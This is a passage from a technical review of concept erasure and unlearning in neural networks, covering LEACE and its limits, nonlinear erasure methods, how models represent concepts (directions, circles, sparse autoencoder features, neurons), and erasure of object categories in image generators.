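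Yet the four combinations of $T$ and $N$ still produce four different numbers, so anyone with the table can look up both values exactly. The formula $5.07R - 1.74R^3$, where $R$ is the remaining number, also gives $T$, up to rounding. The edit has hidden $T$ from one class of predictors without removing any of the information about it.

Even a linear rule can do well if it isn't scored by a convex loss. The sign of $R$ matches $T$ in 90% of examples. A logistic classifier won't learn this rule, because the examples it gets wrong lie nine times as far from zero as those it gets right, and the large penalties for them cancel the gains. But an attacker who counts correct answers could use it. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier defined protection by accuracy, so this representation fails their test even though it passes the one in the LEACE theorem.

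Real representations behave similarly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to remove attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of celebrity faces. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. On new faces, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because the class means coincide exactly only in the original sample. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

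The edit also damages $N$. A linear predictor could explain all of the variance in $N$ before the edit, but only 36% afterwards. If the correlation is $\rho$, the share that remains is $1 - \rho^2$, which is 100% at a correlation of 0, 75% at 0.5, and about 10% at 0.95.

This loss comes from the correlation between $T$ and $N$ in the data used to fit the edit, not from how the model stores them. The model keeps the two attributes in separate coordinates, so deleting the first coordinate would have left $N$ untouched. But LEACE also has to prevent a linear predictor from using $N$ to guess $T$. If $T$ and $N$ had been unrelated in the data, LEACE would have deleted only the first coordinate. The choice of examples therefore partly determines what the target is, even when every label is correct.

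Erasing a detailed label can remove far more of a representation than erasing a yes-or-no one. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case in which the "concept" is a list of as many numbers as the representation has. Each direction in the representation covaries with something on that list, in some cases only weakly, so the only edit that satisfies the LEACE condition exactly is to set the whole representation to zero.

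### Protecting the neighbour

A developer who knows which neighbouring concept matters can try to protect it. SPLINCE, the method introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), adds a second requirement to LEACE. It must remove all covariance with the target and also leave the covariance with a chosen task unchanged.

In the worked example, SPLINCE would turn the representation into $(0.8,\,1) \times (N - 0.8T)/0.36$. This restores the original covariance with $N$ by enlarging the same leftover number. But a new linear predictor trained on the result will make the same predictions as one trained after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds in general for linear predictors trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because the two edits delete the same directions.

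Enlarging what remains after erasure can still help when the later part of the model isn't retrained. Holstege and colleagues tested this with prompts about people's jobs, which a language model continues with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, and keep facts, such as waitresses being women. In the original Llama 2 7B, each extra point on a scale of factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. LEACE reduced that to 12.1, and SPLINCE raised it to 24.3. Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE therefore protected the facts here, but it made their effect stronger than in the original model. It also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

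No linear method can fully escape the conflict. He and colleagues prove this by splitting the covariance between an edited representation $R$ and the target into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(R,T\mid N)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid N],\,\mathbb{E}[T\mid N]\big)$$

The first part is the average covariance among examples with the same value of $N$. The second comes from the association between $N$ and $T$. LEACE makes their sum zero. If $N$ and $T$ are associated, and the edited representation still differs on average with $N$, the second part isn't zero, so the first part has to cancel it. A linear predictor can therefore predict $T$ within at least one group of examples that share a value of $N$. In the worked example, when $N$ is +1, the remaining number $R$ is 0.2 or 1.8 depending on $T$. A linear predictor that is also given $N$ can compute $T$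 exactly as $(N - R)/0.8$.

He and colleagues therefore propose removing only the information about $T$ that the representation carries within groups that share the same $N$. In the example, their version of LEACE would leave $(0.8N,\; N)$. This preserves all of $N$ and removes any information about $T$ beyond what $N$ implies, which is still a lot because $N$ matches $T$ 90% of the time.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the edit. He and colleagues considered a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The X-rays may also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition. Anyone who learns the diagnosis can already guess that the patient may have a tube, so hiding that association doesn't protect anyone. On 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, LEACE lowered a linear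 probe's score for detecting pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, on the same scale as before, while the modified version lowered it only to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest classifiers could still detect tubes about equally well after either edit, with scores of 0.771 and 0.767.

The advantage was much smaller on the celebrity faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, and it wasn't statistically significant across all 85 pairs. The modified edit may also be the wrong choice when the request is to forget something completely, since by design it keeps everything a correlated attribute reveals about it.

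### The most that can survive

These limits concern linear predictors, and a developer may want to protect against every possible classifier. That requires the edited representation, $R$, to be statistically independent of the target. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, work out how much can survive in that case:

$$I(R;X) \le H(X \mid T)$$

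Here $I(R;X)$ is the information, in bits, that the edited representation carries about the original, and $H(X \mid T)$ is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the target is known. The result holds because, if $R$ carries no information about $T$, all its information about $X$ must concern what is left to learn once $T$ is known.

The pair $(T, N)$ holds about 1.47 bits, of which one is $T$, so at most 0.47 bits can survive. Keeping only the product $TN$, which records whether the two attributes agree, reaches this limit. The product is independent of $T$, as required, but it is also independent of $N$, so an edit that is optimal by this measure keeps no information about the neighbour that the developer wanted to preserve.

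Choosing a different edit helps only a little. Once $T$ is perfectly erased from a representation, any guess at $N$ based on that representation must be +1 equally often whether $T$ is +1 or −1. But $N$ is +1 in 90% of cases where $T$ is +1 and in 10% of cases where $T$ is −1, so the best such guess is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. No method or model can improve on this, because the limit follows from the correlation in the data.

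The method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reaches their limit when the representations in one group can be paired off with equally common representations in the other. Otherwise, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. The method also needs a finite set of possible representations and knowledge of how common each one is. With real embeddings, the team had to estimate these frequencies from samples, and they suspect this is why the results were slightly worse.

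### Methods that aim at every classifier

Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could block all nonlinear classifiers without wrecking the representation, unless they knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which a developer couldn't find or remove. Saillenfest and Lemberger, in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), still described the nonlinear case as largely an open problem.

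One early idea was to compute many nonlinear functions of the representation, such as squares and products, and run linear erasure on those. This blocks linear predictors that use those functions, but a classifier can still apply a further nonlinear function to the result, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*.

Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to push a measure of statistical dependence towards zero. On $n$ examples the measure is

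$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ lists how similar each pair of representations is, $L$ does the same for their labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. If similar representations tend to have similar labels, the number is large. With a suitable definition of similarity, its true value is zero only when representation and label are independent, although a finite sample can only give an estimate.

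Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator by training several kinds of nonlinear classifier on the representations it produced and reporting the most accurate. On fine-tuned BERT representations, the best earlier methods left these classifiers 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, and Obliviator brought them close to chance. With profession labels to guide it, Obliviator could remove gender from the representations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. The loss was larger for BERT. Since the biographies were the same, Akbari and colleagues reasonably conclude that much of the loss depends on how a model organises information. The data also matter, because removing race from representations of tweets caused a larger loss when they made race and sentiment more strongly associated in the sample.

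*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers a guarantee. One network compresses the representation, and a second tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the label. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises dependence between the compressed version and the label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero, the compressed version contains everything in the original except the attribute. On BERT representations of biographies, the method kept more information about professions than Obliviator did at the same level of gender leakage, without using any profession labels.

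The guarantee describes a perfect result, which training may not reach. It also assumes that the representation consists of the attribute and other content independent of it. In the worked example, that other content is the product $TN$, and the second network can rebuild $N$ from it only because it is also given $T$. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when the content worth keeping is entangled with the attribute, no method can fully remove the attribute and fully preserve that content.

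### What the labels have to supply

None of these proofs depends on what the labels mean. LEACE equalises the class means for any column of labels, whether it records gender or the day of the week. The results therefore apply to the attribute a developer cares about only to the extent that the labels record it accurately.

In practice, the labels can differ from the concept they stand for. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words as masculine or feminine according to where their embeddings fell along the line from "he" to "she". Before erasure, a linear classifier was almost bound to separate the two groups perfectly, since a weighted sum had produced the labels. Belrose and colleagues used another program to label parts of speech in the language models' text, so they removed part of speech as that program assigned it.

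The effect of labelling errors depends on which examples are mislabelled. Suppose an annotator in the worked example gets 10% of the $T$ labels wrong at random. The covariance between the labels and the representation shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction, so with enough data LEACE makes the same edit as it would with correct labels. If a second annotator also gets 10% wrong, but on the examples where $T$ and $N$ differ, the resulting labels are identical to $N$. LEACE will then hide $N$ from linear predictors and leave $T - 0.8N$, whose sign always gives $T$.

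Both annotators are 90% accurate, but erasure removes the right attribute only when it uses the first annotator's labels. Annotators of a vague concept are more likely to resemble the second, because their disagreements tend to cluster on one kind of item, as they did among McCloskey and Glucksberg's students.

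## How models encode concepts: directions, regions and many small features

LEACE and related methods depend on labels that people supply. A developer might hope to take the concept's boundary from the model instead. If a trained network had a part that represented "vehicle" and nothing else, the developer could delete that part, and the model's own grouping would determine whether lawn-mowers counted as vehicles. Researchers have looked for such parts among directions in the activations, regions bounded by several directions, sparse autoencoder features, and single neurons.

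### Directions

Most of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), this hypothesis holds that features are directions in activation space. Networks consist largely of layers that compute weighted sums, and a weighted sum can read off a direction in one step, so features encoded this way would be easy for later layers to use.

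Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made the idea precise for a language model's last layer. After processing a text, the model has a final row of activations, $\ell$. Every word in its vocabulary has a fixed vector of its own, and the model gives high probability to words whose vectors line up with $\ell$. A vector $v$ then represents a concept $W$, such as "the next word is about an animal", if for every text and every positive $\alpha$

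$$P(W \mid \ell + \alpha v) > P(W \mid \ell), \qquad P(Z \mid \ell + \alpha v) = P(Z \mid \ell)$$

Here $Z$ stands for any concept that can vary freely alongside $W$, such as whether the word is French or English, or any distinction within $W$, such as mammal or bird. The second condition resembles the independence test, but it involves adding a concept rather than removing one.

Park and colleagues prove that if such a vector exists, every animal word lines up with it equally, and no other word lines up with it at all. If "dog" lined up better than "cat", adding the vector would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", so the vector would carry some information about dogs as well as animals. By the same argument, "penguin" and "robin" would have to line up equally with an exact vector for "bird". This is the classical view of concepts in geometric form, and it doesn't allow for Rosch's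 idea that some members of a category are better examples than others.

Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate vectors, with members scattered around one value, other words scattered around zero, and a gap in between. A word in the gap would be a borderline case for the model, and someone would have to decide whether to count it as a member.

### Categories and their parents

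Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope, a solid whose corners are the vectors for those values. Four values give a tetrahedron, but the shape alone is weak evidence because four randomly chosen points almost always form one too.

Their claim about hierarchy is more informative. They prove that the vector for a parent concept is perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors. For example, "animal" is perpendicular to "mammal minus animal", because making a text more about animals shouldn't favour mammals over birds.

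Suppose the vectors are (3, 0, 0) for animal, (3, 2, 0) for mammal and (3, 0, 2) for bird, and a developer wants the model to forget mammals. Deleting the whole mammal direction turns the bird vector into roughly (0.9, −1.4, 2). This removes more than two thirds of the first coordinate, which marks a bird as an animal. Deleting only the difference between mammal and animal, (0, 2, 0), leaves the bird vector unchanged and turns the mammal vector into (3, 0, 0), the vector for animal. The second edit is clearly better for most purposes, but the developer has to know the parent concept to make it.

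Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They took their categories from WordNet, a hand-built database that sorts English words into a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each noun category, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words, then scored the held-out words and a set of random words. Members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and the random words close to 0. When the team randomly reassigned the vectors among the words, the held-out members also averaged about 0.

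The right angles needed more careful checks because almost any two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random one, the right angles disappeared. But every mammal word is also on the list of animal words, and this overlap alone produces right angles, even in a shuffled model. The team therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the animal list no longer contained every mammal word. The right angles then remained in the real model but not in the shuffled one, which seems good evidence that they reflect meaning.

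They also added the direction from plant to animal, which raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average and changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change varied between pairs of words, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the side effects on individual pairs largely cancelled out in the average. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a pair's odds by about 3.4.

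WordNet supplied the word lists, so none of these experiments tested where a category ends in the model. Shuffled lists failed, so the words in a list must be somewhat related in meaning for the list to get a vector. But two lists of vehicles, one with lawn-mowers and one without, would probably both pass. If *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) is right, the grouping also depends on which words people happen to use together.

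The last layer is a special case, and its words are single vocabulary items. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at middle layers and at longer names, such as Babe Ruth. For each level of the hierarchy, they learned a separate linear map from items to their parents, such as from Osaka to Japan. They trained the maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

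In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the correct parent for 89% of people and 68% of places, but only 52% of research topics. Sakata and colleagues also edited the activations, subtracting one parent and adding another, and counted an edit as successful if the model then preferred the new parent. The edits succeeded for 67% of places and 35% of research topics. On the examples that all four of their models knew, they succeeded for 12% to 19% of topics. Research topics are the closest in this study to the subjects that developers want models to forget, so the poor results for them matter more here than the better results for people and places.

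In one of several familiar errors, the maps for Llama 3.1 8B correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish. Sakata and colleagues had kept only items that the model classified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the mistake probably came from the linear map rather than from the model's knowledge. Even where the maps worked, they needed between 150 and 250 dimensions out of several thousand. A hierarchy of places occupies a small space inside the model, but a developer who looks for a single direction will miss most of it.

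### Regions and circles

Concepts might also be regions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the model's representation space in two. A concept is then the region where several of these halves overlap. "Vehicle" might be the region where "has wheels" and "carries people" both exceed their thresholds, which would include wheelchairs and exclude sledges. The overlap of two concepts is a narrower concept, and their union gives a broader one.

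This matches how people often describe a target, but it makes removal harder. For example, a Scottish crime novel is Scottish, a crime story and a novel, and other books share each of those attribute directions. Deleting the "crime" direction would damage the model's knowledge of American thrillers, and deleting the "Scottish" direction would damage its knowledge of Walter Scott. The concept's boundary is also still a problem, because moving any of the thresholds slightly changes which books are inside.

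Some features don't fit on a line. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. A circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, while a straight line would put them at opposite ends. It also makes the arithmetic easy, because counting forward two days means moving two sevenths of the way round. When Engels and colleagues shifted activations around the circle, the models' answers to questions about days changed accordingly.

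Suppose a developer wants a model to forget Wednesday. If the seven days are equally common and each example is labelled "Wednesday" or "not Wednesday", LEACE deletes the direction from the centre of the circle to Wednesday, which leaves one coordinate of the circle's plane.

| Day | Position on the circle | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.97 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.78 |
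| Wednesday | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Thursday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 |
| Friday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.97 |
| Saturday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.43 |
| Sunday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.43 |

The edit meets the LEACE condition, since Wednesday sits at 0 and the other six days average 0. But Wednesday is still 0.43 away from the nearest other day, so any classifier that can detect values near 0 will find it. The distance between Thursday and Friday has fallen from 0.87 to 0.19, and so has the distance between Monday and Tuesday. The edit has therefore blurred four days that the developer meant to keep more than it has blurred Wednesday, the day it was meant to remove.

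In July 2024, researchers at Anthropic argued on their Transformer Circuits Thread that multidimensional features would change little for the study of models. They thought it much more important that features behave linearly, which roughly means that the activations for two features add together and that a stronger feature gives a longer vector. That seems right for reading a model, but the circle makes a considerable difference when the goal is to remove one day from the model.

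Later work also found curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters written so far on the current line as a position along a curve through several dimensions. Sparse autoencoder features divide up this curve, with each feature active over its own stretch. Because the curve is smooth, it has no natural dividing points that would determine the number of stretches.

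### How many concepts a dictionary holds

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers had largely given up on neurons. In its work on dictionary learning, Anthropic (2023) judged that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because so many neurons respond to mixtures of things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions by minimising

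$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where $x$ is the model's activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction from the dictionary, $f$ lists how active each feature is, and $S$ is a penalty that grows as more features switch on. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the weight $\lambda$.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the features sparse autoencoders find could be the model's true units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit breaks into smaller ones). With a canonical set, a developer could count a model's concepts and check whether a target was one of them.

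The known difficulty was feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. For example, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary for the same model had three, covering letters, digits and encoded text. "Mathematics" can likewise split into algebra and geometry. If every split worked like this, a larger dictionary would only divide the same concepts more finely, and a developer could group the pieces back together.

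Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A feature carried new information if adding it improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, and duplicated information already there if it made them worse. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

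Larger dictionaries also combine concepts that smaller ones represent separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination, so each object needs only one active feature, which the sparsity penalty favours. Both dictionaries are valid, but the first makes it easier to target "blue" and the second makes it easier to target "blue square".

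| Request | Six features (colours and shapes) | Nine features (combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget squares | Delete one feature | Delete three features |
| Forget blue squares | No matching feature; deleting "blue" and "square" also damages four of the other eight objects | Delete one feature |

To see whether this happens in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first. It rebuilt the directions of 49,152 features from 2,304 items, using about four for each feature. It split the first autoencoder's feature for Albert Einstein into items for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

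Whether GPT-2 small has a concept of Einstein depends on the size of the dictionary. With the large dictionary, a developer could switch off a single Einstein feature wherever it appears, but a smaller one might contain only features for parts of the concept, which also help represent Marie Curie, the Moon and Germany.

The decomposition is only approximate. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the other 45% might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists. The pieces still carry information about the features they came from. When Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the pieces and asked which of five features they came from, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The study covered two small models and no very large dictionaries, so canonical units may still exist,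 and another method might find them.

Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise people to pick the size that suits their task, giving unlearning as one example. This is sensible advice, but it means that the developer needs to know the target before choosing the dictionary. If the target then appears as a single feature, that is partly because the developer was looking for a dictionary that represents it that way.

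### Holes in a feature

A feature can also seem to represent a concept but be inactive on some examples of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a concept with no borderline cases, the first letter of a word. They asked Gemma-2-2B to name first letters and compared linear probes with features from the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for the model. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

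Chanin and colleagues showed that another feature in the dictionary, one for "short", supplied the missing "starts with S" signal. Its direction pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but on the word "short" it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had little effect.

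They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. "Short" starts with S, so an accurate description needs two active features, one for the word and a general one for starting with S. Suppose the two underlying directions are perpendicular, each feature's direction has length one, and the penalty is the sum of the activations. Describing "short" with both features at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can give the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by about 0.59 each time "short" appears by leaving the general feature inactive.

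Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the autoencoder's unit for the first stopped responding whenever the second was present. The units for the other two features were unaffected.

They found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve it. Sparsity also affected which words a feature covered. Letter features tended to be accurate but miss many words in dictionaries with few active features, and to catch more words but make more errors in dictionaries with many.

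These holes matter for forgetting because many targets are hierarchical, and a general feature may skip the specific items that have their own features. A developer who switched off "starts with S" would leave the model's knowledge of "short" in place. The examples that usually illustrate a feature are those where it is most active, so they wouldn't reveal the omission. A developer can find a split between capital and small letters by looking for two similar features, but an absorbed case is harder to find because it is part of a feature with a different name. The fault in this case lay in the dictionary, since the concept was well defined and the probe could find it.

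### The dispute over neurons

In 2026 several researchers returned to studying neurons, which doesn't require training a second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

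The argument became much more public in October, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field misread its early evidence. The best-known example of an incoherent neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with newer design improvements, keeping the same size and data, and found that at least 99% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

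Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many odd combinations can be explained by how the neuron developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

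Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one views as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Neurons also become more specific in larger networks. A small image model may have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has many for particular kinds of car. This is feature splitting again, caused by a larger model instead of a larger dictionary. Cammarata thinks that what counts as one thing matters little in interpretability, which may be right, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to delete.

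A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

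Random text is an easy test for a description of a neuron. The description "ships" will separate sea stories from recipes without showing whether the neuron fires for canoes, and borderline cases like canoes matter for deciding where a concept ends. Tigges and colleagues also accept that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept. They therefore define a neuron by its role in the model's computation and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

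When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe this technique as reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

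Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Whether it counts as one concept depends on whether we look at the texts that activate it, which mix hacking with scripture, or at its output, where it just adds "John". A developer who deleted it to make the model forget the password tool would also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible, even though the neuron has only one effect on the output.

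Shone and Dunlap also found that facts depend on many neurons, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. These neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. But this also makes it harder to delete a fact without affecting related ones.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile clean neurons with the older evidence for superposition. Linsefors expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not among the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, a method such as RMU, which edits the activations at a whole layer, works in the part of the model where concepts overlap.

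The main reply to Goodfire concerned scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

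The reply also raises a problem with measuring sparsity in mixture-of-experts models. In two such models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet checked for this in the model Goodfire used, where the sorting depends less on what the token is.

These findings mostly don't conflict. The reply measures how many neurons a model needs, while Cammarata's 90% concerns how many jobs each neuron has, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Each neuron could have one clear job, and a model could still need more neurons as it grows. The count matters to a developer either way, because a person can't go through 286,000 labels for every token and decide which belong to a target.

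### Choosing which units belong

Suppose Cammarata is entirely right and every neuron has an accurate label. A developer asked to make a model forget the Titanic would still have to decide what to delete. The Titanic neuron is an obvious choice. It is less clear whether to remove that neuron's weak responses to steam engines, or any neurons for icebergs, shipwrecks, the year 1912 and the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. If the model recalls the sinking through several of these neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest it might, deleting only the Titanic neuron could leave the story recoverable, but deleting all of them would also remove much of the model's knowledge of geography and film history.

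The developer can't settle this from the labels, because each label describes what one neuron does, and many neurons with different functions contribute to the topic. The developer could instead measure which neurons affect the model's answers about the Titanic, as Arora and colleagues did for verbs. This would rank the neurons, but the developer would still have to choose the test questions and where to cut off the ranking. The choice of questions affects the ranking because a question about the ship's lifeboats will involve different neurons from one about the film's soundtrack.

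It can also be hard to tell which parts of a model belong to a skill. Subject-verb agreement has a clear rule and a standard test, but it still involved about 100 neurons, some of which may well help with other grammar. Writing persuasively has no comparable test, so two developers trying to remove it could start from the same fully labelled model and delete different parts.

Readable units make it easier to inspect what a developer has chosen to delete. A developer who deletes a list of labelled neurons can show the list to someone else, who may object to the inclusion of "steam engines", whereas gradient ascent leaves only a large set of changed weights. Labels can also help after unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine unlearned models and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous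 knowledge rather than remove it.

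## Object categories and artistic styles in image generators

Image generators are a good place to test whether erasure stays within a concept's boundary, because people mostly agree on whether a picture contains an everyday object such as a car, and automatic classifiers can check thousands of pictures. If a developer can't remove an object cleanly, vagueness about what counts as that object is unlikely to be the main reason, though it may well be the main reason when the concept is an artistic style.

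### Erasing "vehicle" and keeping the car

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wrote 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects from MS-COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which groups the objects into 11 superclasses such as vehicles, animals and furniture. Each object has 64 prompts, covering its bare name and every combination of three sizes, three colours and three materials, up to "a small red wooden car". The team applied six erasure methods, including ESD, to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures per prompt.

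The researchers checked the pictures with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a label fits a picture by placing images and text in a shared space. Three other models, which answered yes-or-no questions about what each picture contained, gave similar results.

In this benchmark, erasing a concept should remove everything below it in the hierarchy and nothing else. For example, erasing "car" should remove red cars but keep buses. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP detected the concept named in the prompt.

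| Model | Concepts that should be gone | Concepts that should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |

Even with RECE, which erased the most, the model still drew the erased concepts nearly a quarter of the time. UCE did the least damage to the model's ability to draw everything else, but reduced it by more than a quarter.

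Distance from the target explains much of this. Erasure worked most reliably on the target's bare name and its closest variants, while longer descriptions often still produced it. For example, all the methods erased "bird", but the edited models still drew a red bird. Of the concepts outside the target, erasure damaged the closest ones most. After the team erased "blue couch", none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

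Both failures would follow if the edits weaken whatever is close to the target phrase, whether or not it belongs to the target concept, and mostly spare whatever is further away. This would explain why erasing "blue couch" also damages "blue chair", which is close in wording and meaning, and why "small red metallic bird", which is further from "bird", survives when "bird" is erased. A stronger edit would remove more of the distant birds, but it would also damage more of the furniture.

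Saha and colleagues then erased whole superclasses and prompted the models for images of their members. CLIP now classified each picture by superclass. The table shows six of the 11.

| Erased superclass | Unedited model | Range across the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6–95.4 |
| Animal | 92.6 | 89.7–94.8 |
| Food | 94.3 | 87.9–93.8 |
| Furniture | 97.0 | 89.4–97.0 |
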